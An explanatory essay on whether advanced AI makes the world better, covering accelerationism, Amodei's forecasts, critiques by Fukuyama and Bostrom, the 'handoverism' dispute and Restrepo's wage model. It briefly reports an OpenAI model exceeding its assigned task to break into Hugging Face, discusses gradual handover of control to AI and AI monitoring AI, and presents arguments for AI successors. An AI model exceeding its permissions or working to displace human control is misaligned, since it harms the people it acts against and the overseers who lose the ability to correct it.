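# Does advanced AI make the world better, and how much depends on who governs it?

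## The question, the terms and the main positions

Whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) makes the world better is a question in ethics, economics and political theory, and lately a heated one in American politics. It concerns two kinds of AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) can do most or all economically valuable work at least as well as people, and superintelligence is far better than the best humans in almost every field. Some people expect such systems to improve human life largely on their own, so long as markets stay open. Others think the result depends on governance, which covers the laws, ownership rules, company structures and norms that determine how people build, use and share AI. Much of governance concerns control, the practical power to decide what an AI system does and for whom.

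People debating this question often merge three claims: that machines will outperform people, that this will raise total wealth and knowledge, and that people's lives will be better. Each needs its own evidence. The blogger TheZvi reported in *AI #196* that in November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's AI model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. The proof gives the first claim some support, because generations of mathematicians had failed to find one, and it certainly added to human knowledge. Whether it improves anyone's life depends on what people do with it.

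The best-known statement of the aim makes all three claims in one sentence. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote in its 2018 Charter that its mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity", and defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That definition compares a machine's performance with a worker's. It doesn't cover who owns the systems, who receives what they earn or what becomes of the people they outperform. If one firm leased out such a system and kept the proceeds, while a government elsewhere ran an identical system and divided the proceeds equally, both systems would be AGI by the Charter's definition. The benefit to humanity is a separate promise. OpenAI backed it with pledges about its own conduct, including one to avoid uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power", though the company has since restructured.

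OpenAI's other documents vary in how carefully they separate the claim that AI will outperform humans from the claim that everyone will benefit. *Planning for AGI and beyond* defines AGI differently, as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans". This definition leaves out the economy and also doesn't specify who gains. In *AI for human agency*, the company expects double-digit growth in gross domestic product (GDP), which "can raise the floor for everyone", but this wording leaves open whether it will. OpenAI's chief executive was more guarded in April 2026. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote that the good outcome "is not guaranteed", that either a handful of companies or people at large could hold power, and that governments may need new economic models if everyone is to share in the gains. He thus accepts that achieving OpenAI's founding aim of building machines that outperform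 humans would not be enough to ensure a good outcome. *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021) goes further, arguing that the pursuit of autonomous systems that beat humans in itself tends to concentrate power, resources and decisions in an engineering elite.

### Four standards of "better"

People who agree on every forecast can still disagree about whether a future is better, because they judge it by different standards. One standard is total output, the value of everything an economy produces, which GDP roughly measures. Another is summed well-being, which adds up how well each person's life goes. Most versions of it give extra income less weight the more a person already has. A third standard counts only the position of the worst off. The last is people's control over their own lives, meaning whether they can choose their work, leave an employer, vote out a government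 or refuse a machine's decision.

A small example shows how these can differ. Ten people each have 10 units of income. In an unequal alternative, one has 1,000 and the other nine have 5 each. Output rises from 100 to 1,045, but the worst off fall from 10 to 5. Total well-being also falls if it is measured by adding up the natural logarithm of each person's income, a common method that treats a doubling as mattering equally to rich and poor. The equal world scores 10 × ln 10, or about 23.0, and the unequal world scores ln 1,000 + 9 × ln 5, or about 21.4. One person's hundredfold gain adds 4.6 points, while halving the other nine incomes subtracts 6.2.

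The finding that total well-being falls depends on the formula used and on how rich the one person becomes. With square roots instead of logarithms, extra wealth is discounted less steeply, and the total rises from 31.6 to 51.7 in the unequal world. Even with logarithms, the total no longer falls once the rich person has more than 5,120 units. The unequal world is worse by only one standard, the position of the worst off, no matter how rich that person becomes.

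If the rich person hands over 45 units, 4.5 percent of the fortune, the other nine are back at 10. Output is still 1,045 (assuming the transfer itself costs nothing), the sum of logarithms is about 27.6, and nobody is worse off than at the start. A tenfold rise in output is more than enough to compensate everyone, but it does not by itself cause the transfer. Much of the dispute about AI is over whether markets will bring about such a transfer, whether governments must, and whether anyone could make a sufficiently powerful owner pay.

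These figures do not measure people's control over their own lives. Nine people who live on payments that the tenth can stop at any time are as well fed as before but much less free. The extreme case is power concentration, in which a few people or bodies can decide for everyone else without effective checks. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the venture capitalist and AI enthusiast Marc Andreessen (2023) called it "undoubtedly true" that machines remove choices by making decisions for people, but argued that material abundance gives people more freedom than machines take away. His argument depends on the people who lose choices also receiving the abundance.

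Economists call the part of national income paid for work the labour share, and the part paid to owners of productive property the capital share. The unequal world is one possible result of full automation, a state in which machines can do all work that people are paid for. The most important property would then probably include compute, the computing capacity available to run AI systems. Income figures also leave out consumer surplus, the value of a product to its users beyond what they pay for it. A free chatbot that helps someone understand a diagnosis may benefit that person a lot while adding almost nothing to GDP, so GDP can understate a benefit as well as hide how unevenly it is distributed.

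### Accelerationism from Land to Andreessen

Accelerationism is the view that people should deliberately speed up technological development, here AI. The word started as a criticism. According to *A Marxist heresy?*, an article in the journal *Radical Philosophy*, the theorist Benjamin Noys coined it in a 2010 book in order to attack the idea. (Far-right militants who want to hasten social collapse use the same word, but theirs is a separate doctrine.)

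The philosopher Nick Land, who worked at the University of Warwick in the 1990s, gave accelerationism its starkest form. *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (Land, 2017) traces the idea to Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, who in 1972 proposed to "accelerate the process" of the market, and to an 1848 speech in which Karl Marx backed free trade because it would hasten revolution. Land argues that commerce and industry stimulate each other in a runaway feedback loop, unlike a thermostat, which corrects every departure from a set temperature. In this account, the loop has no purpose beyond its own growth, mankind is "its temporary host, not its master", and institutions have less and less time to make decisions. Land does not promise that the process will improve people's lives. The argument is a strong case of technological determinism, the view that human choices cannot much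 alter the course of technology.

Left accelerationists also wanted faster technological progress but rejected Land's fatalism. Williams and Srnicek (2013), in their *#ACCELERATE MANIFESTO for an Accelerationist Politics*, accused Land of confusing speed with acceleration, arguing that capitalism moves fast but only within limits that it leaves unchanged. They noted that the economist John Maynard Keynes had predicted a three-hour working day in 1930, but that decades of technical progress had brought neither less work nor less stress. They wanted existing technology "repurposed towards common ends" rather than destroyed, with economic planning and with democracy understood as "collective self-mastery". They thought technology necessary "but never sufficient without socio-political action". Their manifesto is weaker on who would check the planners, since it also defends secrecy and a "legitimate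 vertical authority".

Land replied that an anti-capitalist version of accelerationism could never gain momentum, because whatever reliably feeds acceleration is, by its essence, capital. According to Land, that version had already dissolved into ordinary socialist politics by 2017. This historical observation may be fair, but the argument about capital proves little because it is true by definition. If "capital" just means whatever speeds things up, no fact could count against the argument. It also leaves open whether a society can steer a technology while accelerating it.

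Effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement begun in 2022, wants AI built fast and directed by markets rather than regulators. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* dates its announcement to a tweet that May by a pseudonymous user, Beff Jezos. In the founding notes, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, published that July, Jezos and bayeslord (2022) argued from physics that matter tends to arrange itself to capture and use up energy, and that life, intelligence and capitalism are successive results of this tendency. The movement aims to further this tendency, or to follow the "will of the universe".

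Their case for markets borrows the statistician Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness improves faster the more its members differ in fitness. Regulation slows adaptation, they reasoned, by making firms and technologies more alike. They added that regulators work from crude models and partial information, and that a hierarchy fails badly when its leaders are corrupt. These last two points are serious objections to central control and do not depend on the physics, which is the weak part of the case. Fitness in Fisher's sense is about what multiplies, which may not be good for anybody, and a tendency in nature is not by itself a reason to help it along. One reader made this objection in a comment on the post, imagining a doctor who refuses to treat a cancer patient because the body's nutrients belong back in the ecosystem. Human benefit is explicitly not the measure in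 the notes, which describe e/acc as having "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for intelligence.

Andreessen turned this into a doctrine about human welfare. His October 2023 manifesto, which Fortune (2023) called effective-accelerationist, takes the phrase "techno-capital machine" from Land and lists both Land and Beff Jezos among its patron saints. Land saw humanity as the machine's temporary host, but Andreessen wrote that the machine "works for us" and that "everything good is downstream of growth". He argues that markets spread the benefits, because people trade only when both sides gain and falling prices reach everyone who buys. He also argues that intelligence improves everything and that inventors keep only a small share of the value they create. Of the pro-market versions of accelerationism, his is the one that explicitly claims acceleration improves people's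 lives, and it is the most influential in 2026.

### Who holds which position in late 2026

Market accelerationists hold that capable machines and open markets are enough, and that regulation mostly does harm. eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, says this camp includes Andreessen, the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang and Garry Tan, who runs the start-up incubator Y Combinator. Tan argues that safety rules hurt competition because small firms, unlike large ones, cannot absorb the cost. In *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide for the American broadcaster NPR, McQue (2026) separates the e/acc movement from a more nationalist "tech right", which opposes regulation mainly because China might overtake the United States. Of the two, only e/acc opposes regulation in order to make the world as a whole better.

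A looser group thinks the benefit depends on governance. It includes Siddarth and colleagues, as well as AI ethicists such as the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who worry about biased systems, surveillance and the power of technology companies today. It also includes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI because he thought it did not take the dangers seriously enough. Critics call this hypocritical because his company builds frontier systems. OpenAI belongs to the group too, at least in its stated position. Part of this group favours differential technological development, or speeding up protective or helpful technologies relative to dangerous ones. Altman gives two examples, countermeasures that work against any pathogen and AI that repairs insecure software before attackers reach it. On the populist right, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon wants slower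 development, a national regulator and China cut off from American AI.

Others would not build superintelligence at all, whoever owned it. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a permanent ban and a treaty with China. The theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued for two decades that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out humanity, leaving no gains to share. TheZvi described a milder position under debate in November 2026, that perhaps people should not build such machines if doing so requires handing power over to them, or if they can avoid the handover only by doing something worse.

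Another group expects institutions to determine how fast AI changes society. McQue calls it the "AI as a normal technology" group, after a phrase of the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Its members reject both the utopian and the catastrophic forecasts. They think AI matters a great deal, but that firms, professions and governments absorb any technology slowly, and that how well these institutions adapt will shape what people get from AI.

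These camps overlap. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, founded a political fund with Andreessen and the investor Ben Horowitz to back pro-AI candidates, while by late November OpenAI itself was proposing a common yardstick for pacing AI development. Each side says that money drives the other. Accelerationists accuse the worriers of acting for companies that want regulation to crush their rivals. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, replied that industry insiders and political groups are amplifying that accusation, but granted that well-funded groups promote the warnings too. Both sides may be right about the money, but neither accusation shows that the other side's arguments are wrong.

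The sides' disagreements are easier to study than their motives. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to extract 1,943 conclusions, with the reasoning behind them, from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. They then paired optimistic with pessimistic conclusions and asked whether one speaker could consistently hold both. The pairs were contradictory in 82 percent of cases on human extinction but only 37 percent on jobs, which suggests that optimists and pessimists about work are often talking about different things. On both subjects, the contradictions were mainly over forecasts and what causes what, and seldom over present facts. The sample is one podcast's guests, and the method captures the reasons people gave, which may differ from why they hold their beliefs.

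One of their comparisons, between Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio, comes very close to the question of who benefits. Both men expect AI to eliminate jobs. They disagree about whether the gains will concentrate and whether displaced workers will recover without government help, and evidence can bear on both questions. They also disagree about whether the change is worth the instability, and whether a transition that is good on average still calls for policy to help those it hurts. More accurate forecasts would not settle that last disagreement, because the two men would still be using different standards of "better".

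## Does greater machine ability make the world better in itself?

Andreessen's optimism rests on an argument about intelligence in general, which he published a few months before his manifesto. According to AIwire's *‘AI Will Save the World’ Says Marc Andreessen* (2023), he called AI a way to make everything people care about better, because it can strengthen human intelligence and so improve schoolwork, job performance, creativity and health. The manifesto went further. Jones (2023) noted that Andreessen there called AI a "philosopher's stone" that can cure illnesses and stop pandemics. As premises, the argument runs like this:

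1. Intelligence solves problems.
2. Solving problems improves people's lives.
3. AI adds a great deal of intelligence, which people own and control.
4. So more AI makes everything that people care about better.

Each premise is true in many cases, but the conclusion follows only if they hold generally. A locked door is a problem for a burglar, and solving it doesn't improve the householder's life. The conclusion also holds only if problems remain unsolved for lack of intelligence, and if people lose nothing important when machines solve them. The premise about control is doubtful too. Andreessen dismissed the fear of killer AI, arguing that people build, own and control these systems. But Business Today's *Machine vs. man*, from September 2026, describes an OpenAI model that went beyond its assigned task and broke into the AI start-up Hugging Face on its own, so OpenAI did not fully control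 a model it owned.

The psychologist Steven Pinker doubts that intelligence is a single quantity that can grow without limit. He argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will surpass humans. This is a good answer to the doubt about whether machines can outdo people, but it doesn't show how much a more intelligent machine could achieve if it still had to wait for the results of experiments.

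### Amodei's list of benefits

The most detailed attempt to work that out is Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). The Foundation for American Innovation's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* (2025) praised it as an exception to the usual vague talk of "curing disease". Amodei imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, works 10 to 100 times faster than people and can carry out tasks lasting weeks. He then asks what each field would gain from extra intelligence when other things may be in short supply, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots.

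Amodei's best case is biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, drives more than half of the field's progress. He thinks more talent could speed up these discoveries tenfold. The same few researchers often make them, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many also came later than they could have. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realize they could edit genes with it. And since many of the discoveries don't depend on one another, machines could pursue them in parallel. Cells, animals and patients would still take time to respond, so he expects 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years but doubts that 100 years of progress could happen in one.

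Amodei guesses that this would make it possible to reliably prevent and treat nearly all natural infectious disease, cut cancer cases and deaths by 95 percent or more, cure most mental illness, and extend the human lifespan to about 150 years. He admits that he didn't use a rigorous method to make these predictions. The tenfold figure is the weakest part of the argument. Scientists who make one famous discovery also get better laboratories and better students, so their repeated success isn't due to skill alone, and the remaining discoveries may be harder than those already made. Still, even a tenth of what Amodei describes would be among the greatest improvements in human life so far.

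He is less confident about poverty, because economies involve many people whom no one can simply out-think. His "dream scenario" is growth of 20 percent a year in developing countries, half from better economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology. He says this would raise sub-Saharan Africa from about $2,000 of GDP per person to China's current level in five to ten years. At 20 percent a year, it would take closer to ten, since $2,000 becomes about $5,000 in five years and $12,400 in ten. Population growth would lower both figures.

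Since 2024, machine ability has advanced faster than these benefits have arrived. Amodei's definition of powerful AI included proving unsolved theorems, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis meets that part of it. His medical forecasts are not yet due, because their five to ten years begin only when powerful AI exists, which he thought might be as early as 2026. Computer security changed sooner. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay based on a Harvard lecture, describes critical flaws that AI systems found in core internet infrastructure, and an urgent effort to fix software worldwide. By then Amodei had turned to the dangers, and *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) called it "deeply unclear" whether social and political systems are mature enough for the power that AI will give people.

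### Whose ends ability serves

A system that finds a flaw in a program helps both the engineer who wants to patch it and the thief who wants to break in. The same is true in biology, where Amodei has the greatest hopes for AI. Business Today reported that Anthropic had found more than five cases between December 2025 and August 2026 in which people used Claude to support the development of biological weapons, though it lacked the evidence to show that they meant to attack anyone.

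In *Daedalus, or Science and the Future* (1923), the biologist J. B. S. Haldane predicted that wind would power Britain and that children would grow in artificial wombs. He thought that applied science tends to magnify injustices until people can no longer bear them and put an end to them, so that greater power forces moral progress, though he knew that science could also arm the cruel. The philosopher Bertrand Russell replied in *Icarus, or the Future of Science* (1924) that he feared people would use science "to promote the power of dominant groups, rather than to make men happy". He thought science had made nobody kinder or more self-controlled, and had made whole nations better at acting on their hatreds. He imagined physiologists kidnapping the world's rulers and injecting them with benevolence, but noted that the physiologists would first have to take the drug themselves.

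The century that followed produced evidence for both men's views. By Amodei's rounded figures, life expectancy rose from about 40 years to about 75, but scientists also built the hydrogen bomb. A defender of Andreessen can fairly answer that the overall result was good, because most people use new powers to get ordinary things such as health and comfort. But Haldane's mechanism works only if people can act on their outrage. It fails if the harm kills them or if they can't remove their ruler.

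Both Haldane and Russell treated science as a power that its holder can use for any purpose. The political theorist Langdon Winner disputed this in "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" (1980). He argued that a design can settle a conflict without anyone intending it. Researchers at the University of California developed a tomato harvester so expensive that it suited only large farms, and the number of tomato growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, though the crop grew. The harvester supports his argument better than his best-known example does. He wrote that the planner Robert Moses had built low bridges over Long Island's parkways to keep out buses, and with them poor and black New Yorkers, but the sociologist Bernward Joerges pointed out in 1999 that the rules barred buses from those roads anyway. Winner also thought that a few technologies require a particular kind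 of authority, as the atom bomb requires a strict chain of command.

If Winner is right, AI may suit some ends better than others, and Amodei thinks it does. He expects it to advance health almost by its nature, but sees "no strong reason" to believe it will favour democracy and peace in the same way, and he worries that it will improve propaganda and surveillance, which help autocrats. The difference is that an enemy in a conflict can use AI too, unlike a disease. So Amodei, who gives the best list of AI's benefits, still rejects the conclusion that more intelligence makes everything better.

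### Problems that do not wait for intelligence

Good intentions would not be enough either. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama once heard an engineer from a leading AI company suggest that AGI would soon provide clean drinking water to struggling cities in poor countries. In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, Fukuyama answers that people already know what a good water system looks like but face many obstacles to building one. Residents don't want to pay more for water, unionised workers fear for their jobs, business owners don't want the street dug up, and the finance minister has other priorities. In many places, armed gangs buy water where it is cheap and resell it at extortionate prices. Fukuyama thinks a superintelligent machine might understand all these obstacles and still be unable to overcome them. He argues similarly that, for an economy to grow, it isn't enough for a machine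 to design a better product, because someone still has to build it, see how it fails and change the design.

He goes too far in saying that the machine would have *no* way. Some people are much better than others at striking bargains, and a clever plan might compensate the workers and spread the cost so that residents accept it. Amodei cites health campaigns that worked in very poor countries, above all the one that eradicated smallpox. He also describes inventions that reduce the need for cooperation. A malaria vaccine that people take once is easier to deliver than a treatment for every infection, and genetically altered mosquitoes could spread through a region without anyone being treated. Mobile phones reached most of sub-Saharan Africa through ordinary trade.

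These replies cover problems that an invention can get around, but someone would have to defeat the gangs. A machine that could defeat them and outmanoeuvre the finance minister would hold political power over the city, and its residents would have good reason to ask who was directing it. The better a machine is at overcoming human opposition, the more the result depends on which people it is used against.

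Fukuyama has also written that he came to appreciate AI's real dangers as he learned more about where it might lead. This is consistent with his opinion above, because someone can poison a water system without the cooperation of the thousands of people needed to build one.

### Living in a solved world

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would be left for people to do if the machines worked, their owners meant well and institutions were excellent. In his "solved world", people lose paid work and, more seriously, the practical reasons to exercise, shop, cook and bring up children. A pill gives the benefits of exercise, a machine knows better than you do which sofa you will like, and a robot may be better than you at calming your child. People also value being useful to others, which is hard when machines can always give better help.

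Bostrom doesn't conclude that life in such a world would be bad. People would still have pleasure, rich experience and activities they enjoy for their own sake. They could also set themselves goals that no machine can reach for them. The philosopher Bernard Suits had illustrated this with golf. Anyone could carry the ball to the hole by hand, but a golfer wants to get it there with a club. Other people, or a tradition, can also give someone a task that only that person can fulfil. If a bride asks her brother to sing at her wedding, a machine can't fulfil that request for him, even if it sings better.

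Amodei is more optimistic. He thinks it is a mistake to call a task meaningless because an AI could do it better, since most people aren't the best in the world at anything and don't seem to mind. He swims and plays video games without producing anything of economic value, and he believes that meaning comes mostly from human relationships. His argument is convincing for swimming but less convincing for nursing or research, where much of the point is that someone is better off because you did the work.

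The novelist Iain M. Banks imagined a society of this kind, the Culture, in which AI "Minds" run everything and people live in comfort. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, looked for a future with superintelligence that he would want to live in, and even this one did not satisfy him. He cited the critic Gavin Leech's observation that Banks's human characters are nearly always acting as agents of a Mind when they do something important. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, replies that markets, organisations and other forces far larger than any individual already dominate people's lives.

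The reply is only partly right, because people can sometimes leave an organisation or vote its leaders out, while the citizens of the Culture depend on the Minds' goodwill. A solved world might therefore be worse than the present one by the standard of control over one's own life. It would be far better by the other three standards, and I doubt many parents of a sick child would turn down a machine's cure so that human doctors could keep their sense of purpose.

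### Machines as successors

Some thinkers would accept a world without human control, or even without humans, if the machines that replaced them were valuable enough. The founding notes of e/acc suggest this view by disclaiming any allegiance to biological life. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system by trial, error and reward), has argued that people should prepare for succession by AI and stop fearing it. He reasons that humanity has no common plan, that researchers will figure out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will eventually gain the most resources and power.

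Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI research firm, is more selective. He calls a machine a "worthy successor" if it is so capable and so morally valuable that people would gladly let it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. He wants such a machine to be conscious and to keep extending what life can do, and he thinks companies racing each other are unlikely to build one.

The best argument for this view starts from the premise that pain and joy matter whatever species feels them, and it doesn't depend on Sutton's forecast. If machines could one day have richer experiences than people, care for one another more deeply and understand far more, an impartial observer would have to count their lives in full. Few people regret that modern humans replaced earlier ones, or that children outlive their parents and change their parents' values, so rejecting a better successor because it is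 made of silicon looks like prejudice.

But the argument works only if the machines feel something, and there is no accepted test for that. In his earlier book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described a civilisation with highly advanced technology but no conscious beings as a Disneyland without children. Faggella answers this objection by making consciousness a condition of the handover, but someone would have to verify it beforehand because nobody could correct a mistake afterwards. Sutton, by contrast, predicts that power will go to whatever is most intelligent, whether or not it feels anything.

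Consent is harder to deal with. Parents choose to have children, but most people have not chosen AI successors, and the engineers of a few companies have no authority to give away everyone else's future. Inventors have never asked the whole world for permission, but after most earlier inventions people were still there to object, regulate and change course.

If only the sum of well-being counts, a large enough population of happy machines would justify the deaths of the eight billion people alive now. Some philosophers would accept that conclusion, but it is at least as reasonable to take it as evidence against using the sum alone. There may also be no need to choose between people and machines, because a universe with room for valuable machines may have room for people too. Nielsen thinks the move to posthumanity will probably be the most important event of the century, but he expects many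 kinds of posthumanity rather than a single successor to humanity.

### The dispute over "handoverism"

A milder idea, "handoverism", caused a public quarrel in November 2026. It means letting well-intentioned AI systems take over important decisions while people live on under their direction. According to TheZvi, the news site Axios reported that executives at other AI companies were attacking a view they considered common inside Anthropic, that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. Critics told Axios that this would be a slippery slope to giving up free will. Axios also cited an old Anthropic slide that came out in a lawsuit. The slide, quoted in Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, described the company's vision of a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

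Amodei called the accusation absurd. He compared rule by AI to autocracy, whose defenders have claimed since ancient times that it makes faster and better decisions than democracy. Even if that were true, he wrote, people should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency. He distinguished governing from doing a job, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, which he thinks machines should often do. But he would limit how far AI builds its own successors, and said Anthropic does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision. TheZvi found this consistent with Amodei's earlier public statements, and called the accusation uncharitable because people already leave some decisions to AI when they use it to write software.

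Amodei's answer deals with a deliberate handover. *The Silent Consensus*, written in a personal capacity and published on OpenAI's site, warns of one that nobody decides on. If a company's AI systems do the research, negotiate the contracts and allocate the capital better than people can, even people with AI to help them, human managers only slow the company down. Its owners then have a strong reason to hand control to the AI, and competition pushes every other company to do the same. Human primacy ends whether the machines then treat people generously or people gradually lose all influence, and the paper's author thinks many in the industry quietly expect this.

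Buterin had made a similar case in 2023. He compared a superintelligent machine under human orders to an adult who is legally the slave of an eight-year-old but could probably talk the child into signing papers to free them. Nielsen thought this plausible but incomplete, since computers play chess far better than people and there is no sign of them taking over the world championship. Chess may be a poor comparison, though, because its audience wants to see humans play, while a company's customers mostly want a good product at a low price.

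Others in the industry disagree about whether people can or should resist. A pseudonymous OpenAI employee, roon, wrote that it is easy to oppose a handover in principle, but that betting on the machines has been the best predictor of any organisation's success in recent decades. Organisations, he wrote, end up giving more and more of themselves to the process. The writer Ruxandra Teslo told the *New York Times* that reducing human agency has become a stated goal of technology for the first time, and that some people in Silicon Valley want an outside force to stop them because they feel they can't stop themselves. Elon Musk repeated his view that people will be like pet Labradors once superintelligence arrives, though he has also backed technology to connect human brains to computers so that people can keep up. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had said in September, according to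 Business Today, that AI is not worth pursuing unless it helps humanity and stays under human control.

Several researchers want to keep people in charge. By TheZvi's account, the alignment researcher Jan Leike denied sharing any silent consensus. The computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed using AI to monitor AI, so that trustworthy systems stay ahead of untrustworthy ones and keep them too weak to endanger the world. Barak also said that people will lose control on the current path. His plan needs a cap on the speed of progress, and he doesn't know how to set or enforce one. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, made the more modest request that companies report to the government how much of their AI development they have automated.

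TheZvi thinks that most AI companies dislike handoverism but have nothing better to offer, which leaves him with not building superintelligence. Obsolete reaches a similar conclusion by arguing from consent. Amodei has told CBS that elected governments might one day oversee the technology jointly, but a legitimate democratic process would start with the question of whether to build it. Obsolete maintains that nobody voted for AGI or would if given the chance. The claim about how people would vote is a prediction that needs evidence. Anthropic's founders did not wait for a vote, but elected governments have had the legal power to stop them and have so far let them continue.

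## Economic models of who is paid when machines do the work

Most people live on what they earn, so a great deal depends for them on whether anyone will pay for their work once machines can do it better. Andreessen is confident that someone will. His manifesto cites comparative advantage, a principle from the economics of trade, which he says "guarantees high employment regardless of the level of technology" in a properly free market. He adds that markets pay workers according to their productivity, so technology that raises productivity also raises wages. George (2026), in *The “AI Job Apocalypse” Is a Complete Fantasy*, defends a similar position for Andreessen's investment firm. He accuses pessimists of the "lump-of-labor" fallacy, the belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, so that people lose whatever machines take over. He replies that human wants have no such limit.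 That may be true, but it doesn't show that the work will pay well, since an economy could have endless jobs at a dollar a day.

### Comparative advantage

Comparative advantage explains why someone who is worse than others at everything can still find work. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economist Noah Smith gives the textbook example of a venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary but hires one anyway. Time the venture capitalist spends typing is time not spent making deals, a loss economists call the opportunity cost of typing. The secretary gives up much less by typing, and so has the comparative advantage in it despite being slower.

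Smith applies this to AI with made-up numbers. A certain amount of compute can produce $1,000 of value in an hour of work as a doctor, or $2,000 as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces $200 in the same hour. The AI is five times as productive as the human at medicine, but the compute produces $1,000 more in engineering, so it is used there and the human treats the patient.

The argument needs a limit on AI that doesn't apply to people. Smith thinks compute is one, since there is only so much of it at any moment and human brains don't use any. He thinks making more wouldn't remove the limit, because a richer society would find more valuable uses for it. But he says only that plentiful, well-paid human work is possible. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but their number collapsed after cars arrived because people had better uses for the land and care they needed.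 AI's owners might likewise bid up the price of energy until other people couldn't afford food. When Smith reposted the essay in 2026, he added that it could be read as a case for laws to stop data centres from taking too much of the energy and land that people need. Smith, one of the best-known defenders of Andreessen's argument, therefore thinks governments may have to protect the conditions that make it work, while Andreessen relies on the market alone.

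Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* points out that the principle of comparative advantage shows that both sides gain from trade, but not that the weaker side earns enough to eat.

Smith's example also limits the human doctor's pay to what the compute needed to replace her could earn elsewhere. A machine could do her $200 hour of work with a fifth of the compute, which would otherwise produce $400 of engineering. If she charged more than $400 for the hour, her patients would do better to outbid the engineers for that compute.

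### Restrepo's model

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo, who also sits on an economic advisory council at Anthropic, works out what follows from this ceiling. He assumes that AGI exists, in the sense that some finite amount of compute can do any kind of work that people do, and that the supply of compute keeps growing without limit.

For each kind of work, the amount that gets done is

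X = L + Q/α

where L is the work people do, Q is the compute assigned to it, and α is the compute needed to match one unit of human work. A low α means a machine can do the job cheaply. Therapy might have a very high α because patients value the human touch, but Restrepo assumes that enough compute could make up for its absence.

He then divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Output can't keep rising unless bottleneck work expands or becomes infinitely valuable. He thinks this kind probably includes producing food and energy, science, logistics and keeping order. Supplementary work, such as crafts, hospitality and customer support, is valuable, but the economy can keep growing without more of it. He suspects that academic economics is supplementary too.

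Machines end up doing at least part of every bottleneck job. Suppose they left one such job entirely to people. Compute would keep growing and the number of people would not, so everything else would expand while this job held the economy back. The job's value would rise until it was worth moving some compute there. *We Wont Be Missed*, Restrepo's slides for the paper, illustrates this with bread and wine. If machines only baked and people only made wine, as comparative advantage seems to imply they should, growing compute would produce more and more bread but the same amount of wine, and people would want machines in the vineyards as well.

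This is consistent with comparative advantage. Even in the textbook theory, a large enough country makes both goods and sets their relative price, while its small partner specialises. In this case, AI is the large country. People still do best by specialising in the work that saves the most compute, but AI can now do that work too.

Once machines share in all bottleneck work, a worker is worth the compute that he or she saves. Someone who does a unit of work with an α of 5 frees five units of compute for other uses. The economy then draws on a single pool, made up of its compute plus its workers measured in compute. If doubling every input doubles output, which economists call constant returns to scale, then output is proportional to this pool. In the simplest case, where all work is bottleneck work,

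Y = A × (Q + H)

where Y is output, Q is now all the compute in the economy, H is all human work measured by the compute needed to replace it, and A is the output from one unit of compute. People and machines used to multiply each other's contributions, and now they only add to them.

In a competitive market, workers earn what they add to output, so total wages are A × H and the labour share is H/(Q + H). H can't grow much with a fixed number of people, while Q grows without limit, so the labour share tends to zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, that the world's computers can now perform about 10²¹, and that they might eventually reach 10⁵⁴.

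The wage ceiling also applies to supplementary work. If that work paid more than the cost of the compute needed to replace it, someone would use the compute instead. Fortune (2026) reported Restrepo as arguing that most human work won't be automated because it isn't important enough. The paper more cautiously calls it an "intriguing possibility" that machines may never take over much of today's work. In either case, people would keep the remaining jobs because they do them cheaply.

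### A worked example

Suppose that replacing all human work would always take 100 units of compute, and that each unit of compute produces one unit of output. The table shows what happens as compute grows.

| Compute | Total output | Total wages | Labour share | Revenue from a 10% tax on compute income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 50% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 100 | 9% | 100 |
| 10,000 | 10,100 | 100 | 1% | 1,000 |

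In Restrepo's economy, workers don't get poorer, but they gain nothing from the growth. Output per worker rises about fiftyfold while the wage stays the same. Andreessen's argument misses this because a competitive market pays workers what one more worker would add, not the average output per worker. The two can rise together as long as new machines need people to run them, but the machines in Restrepo's economy run without people.

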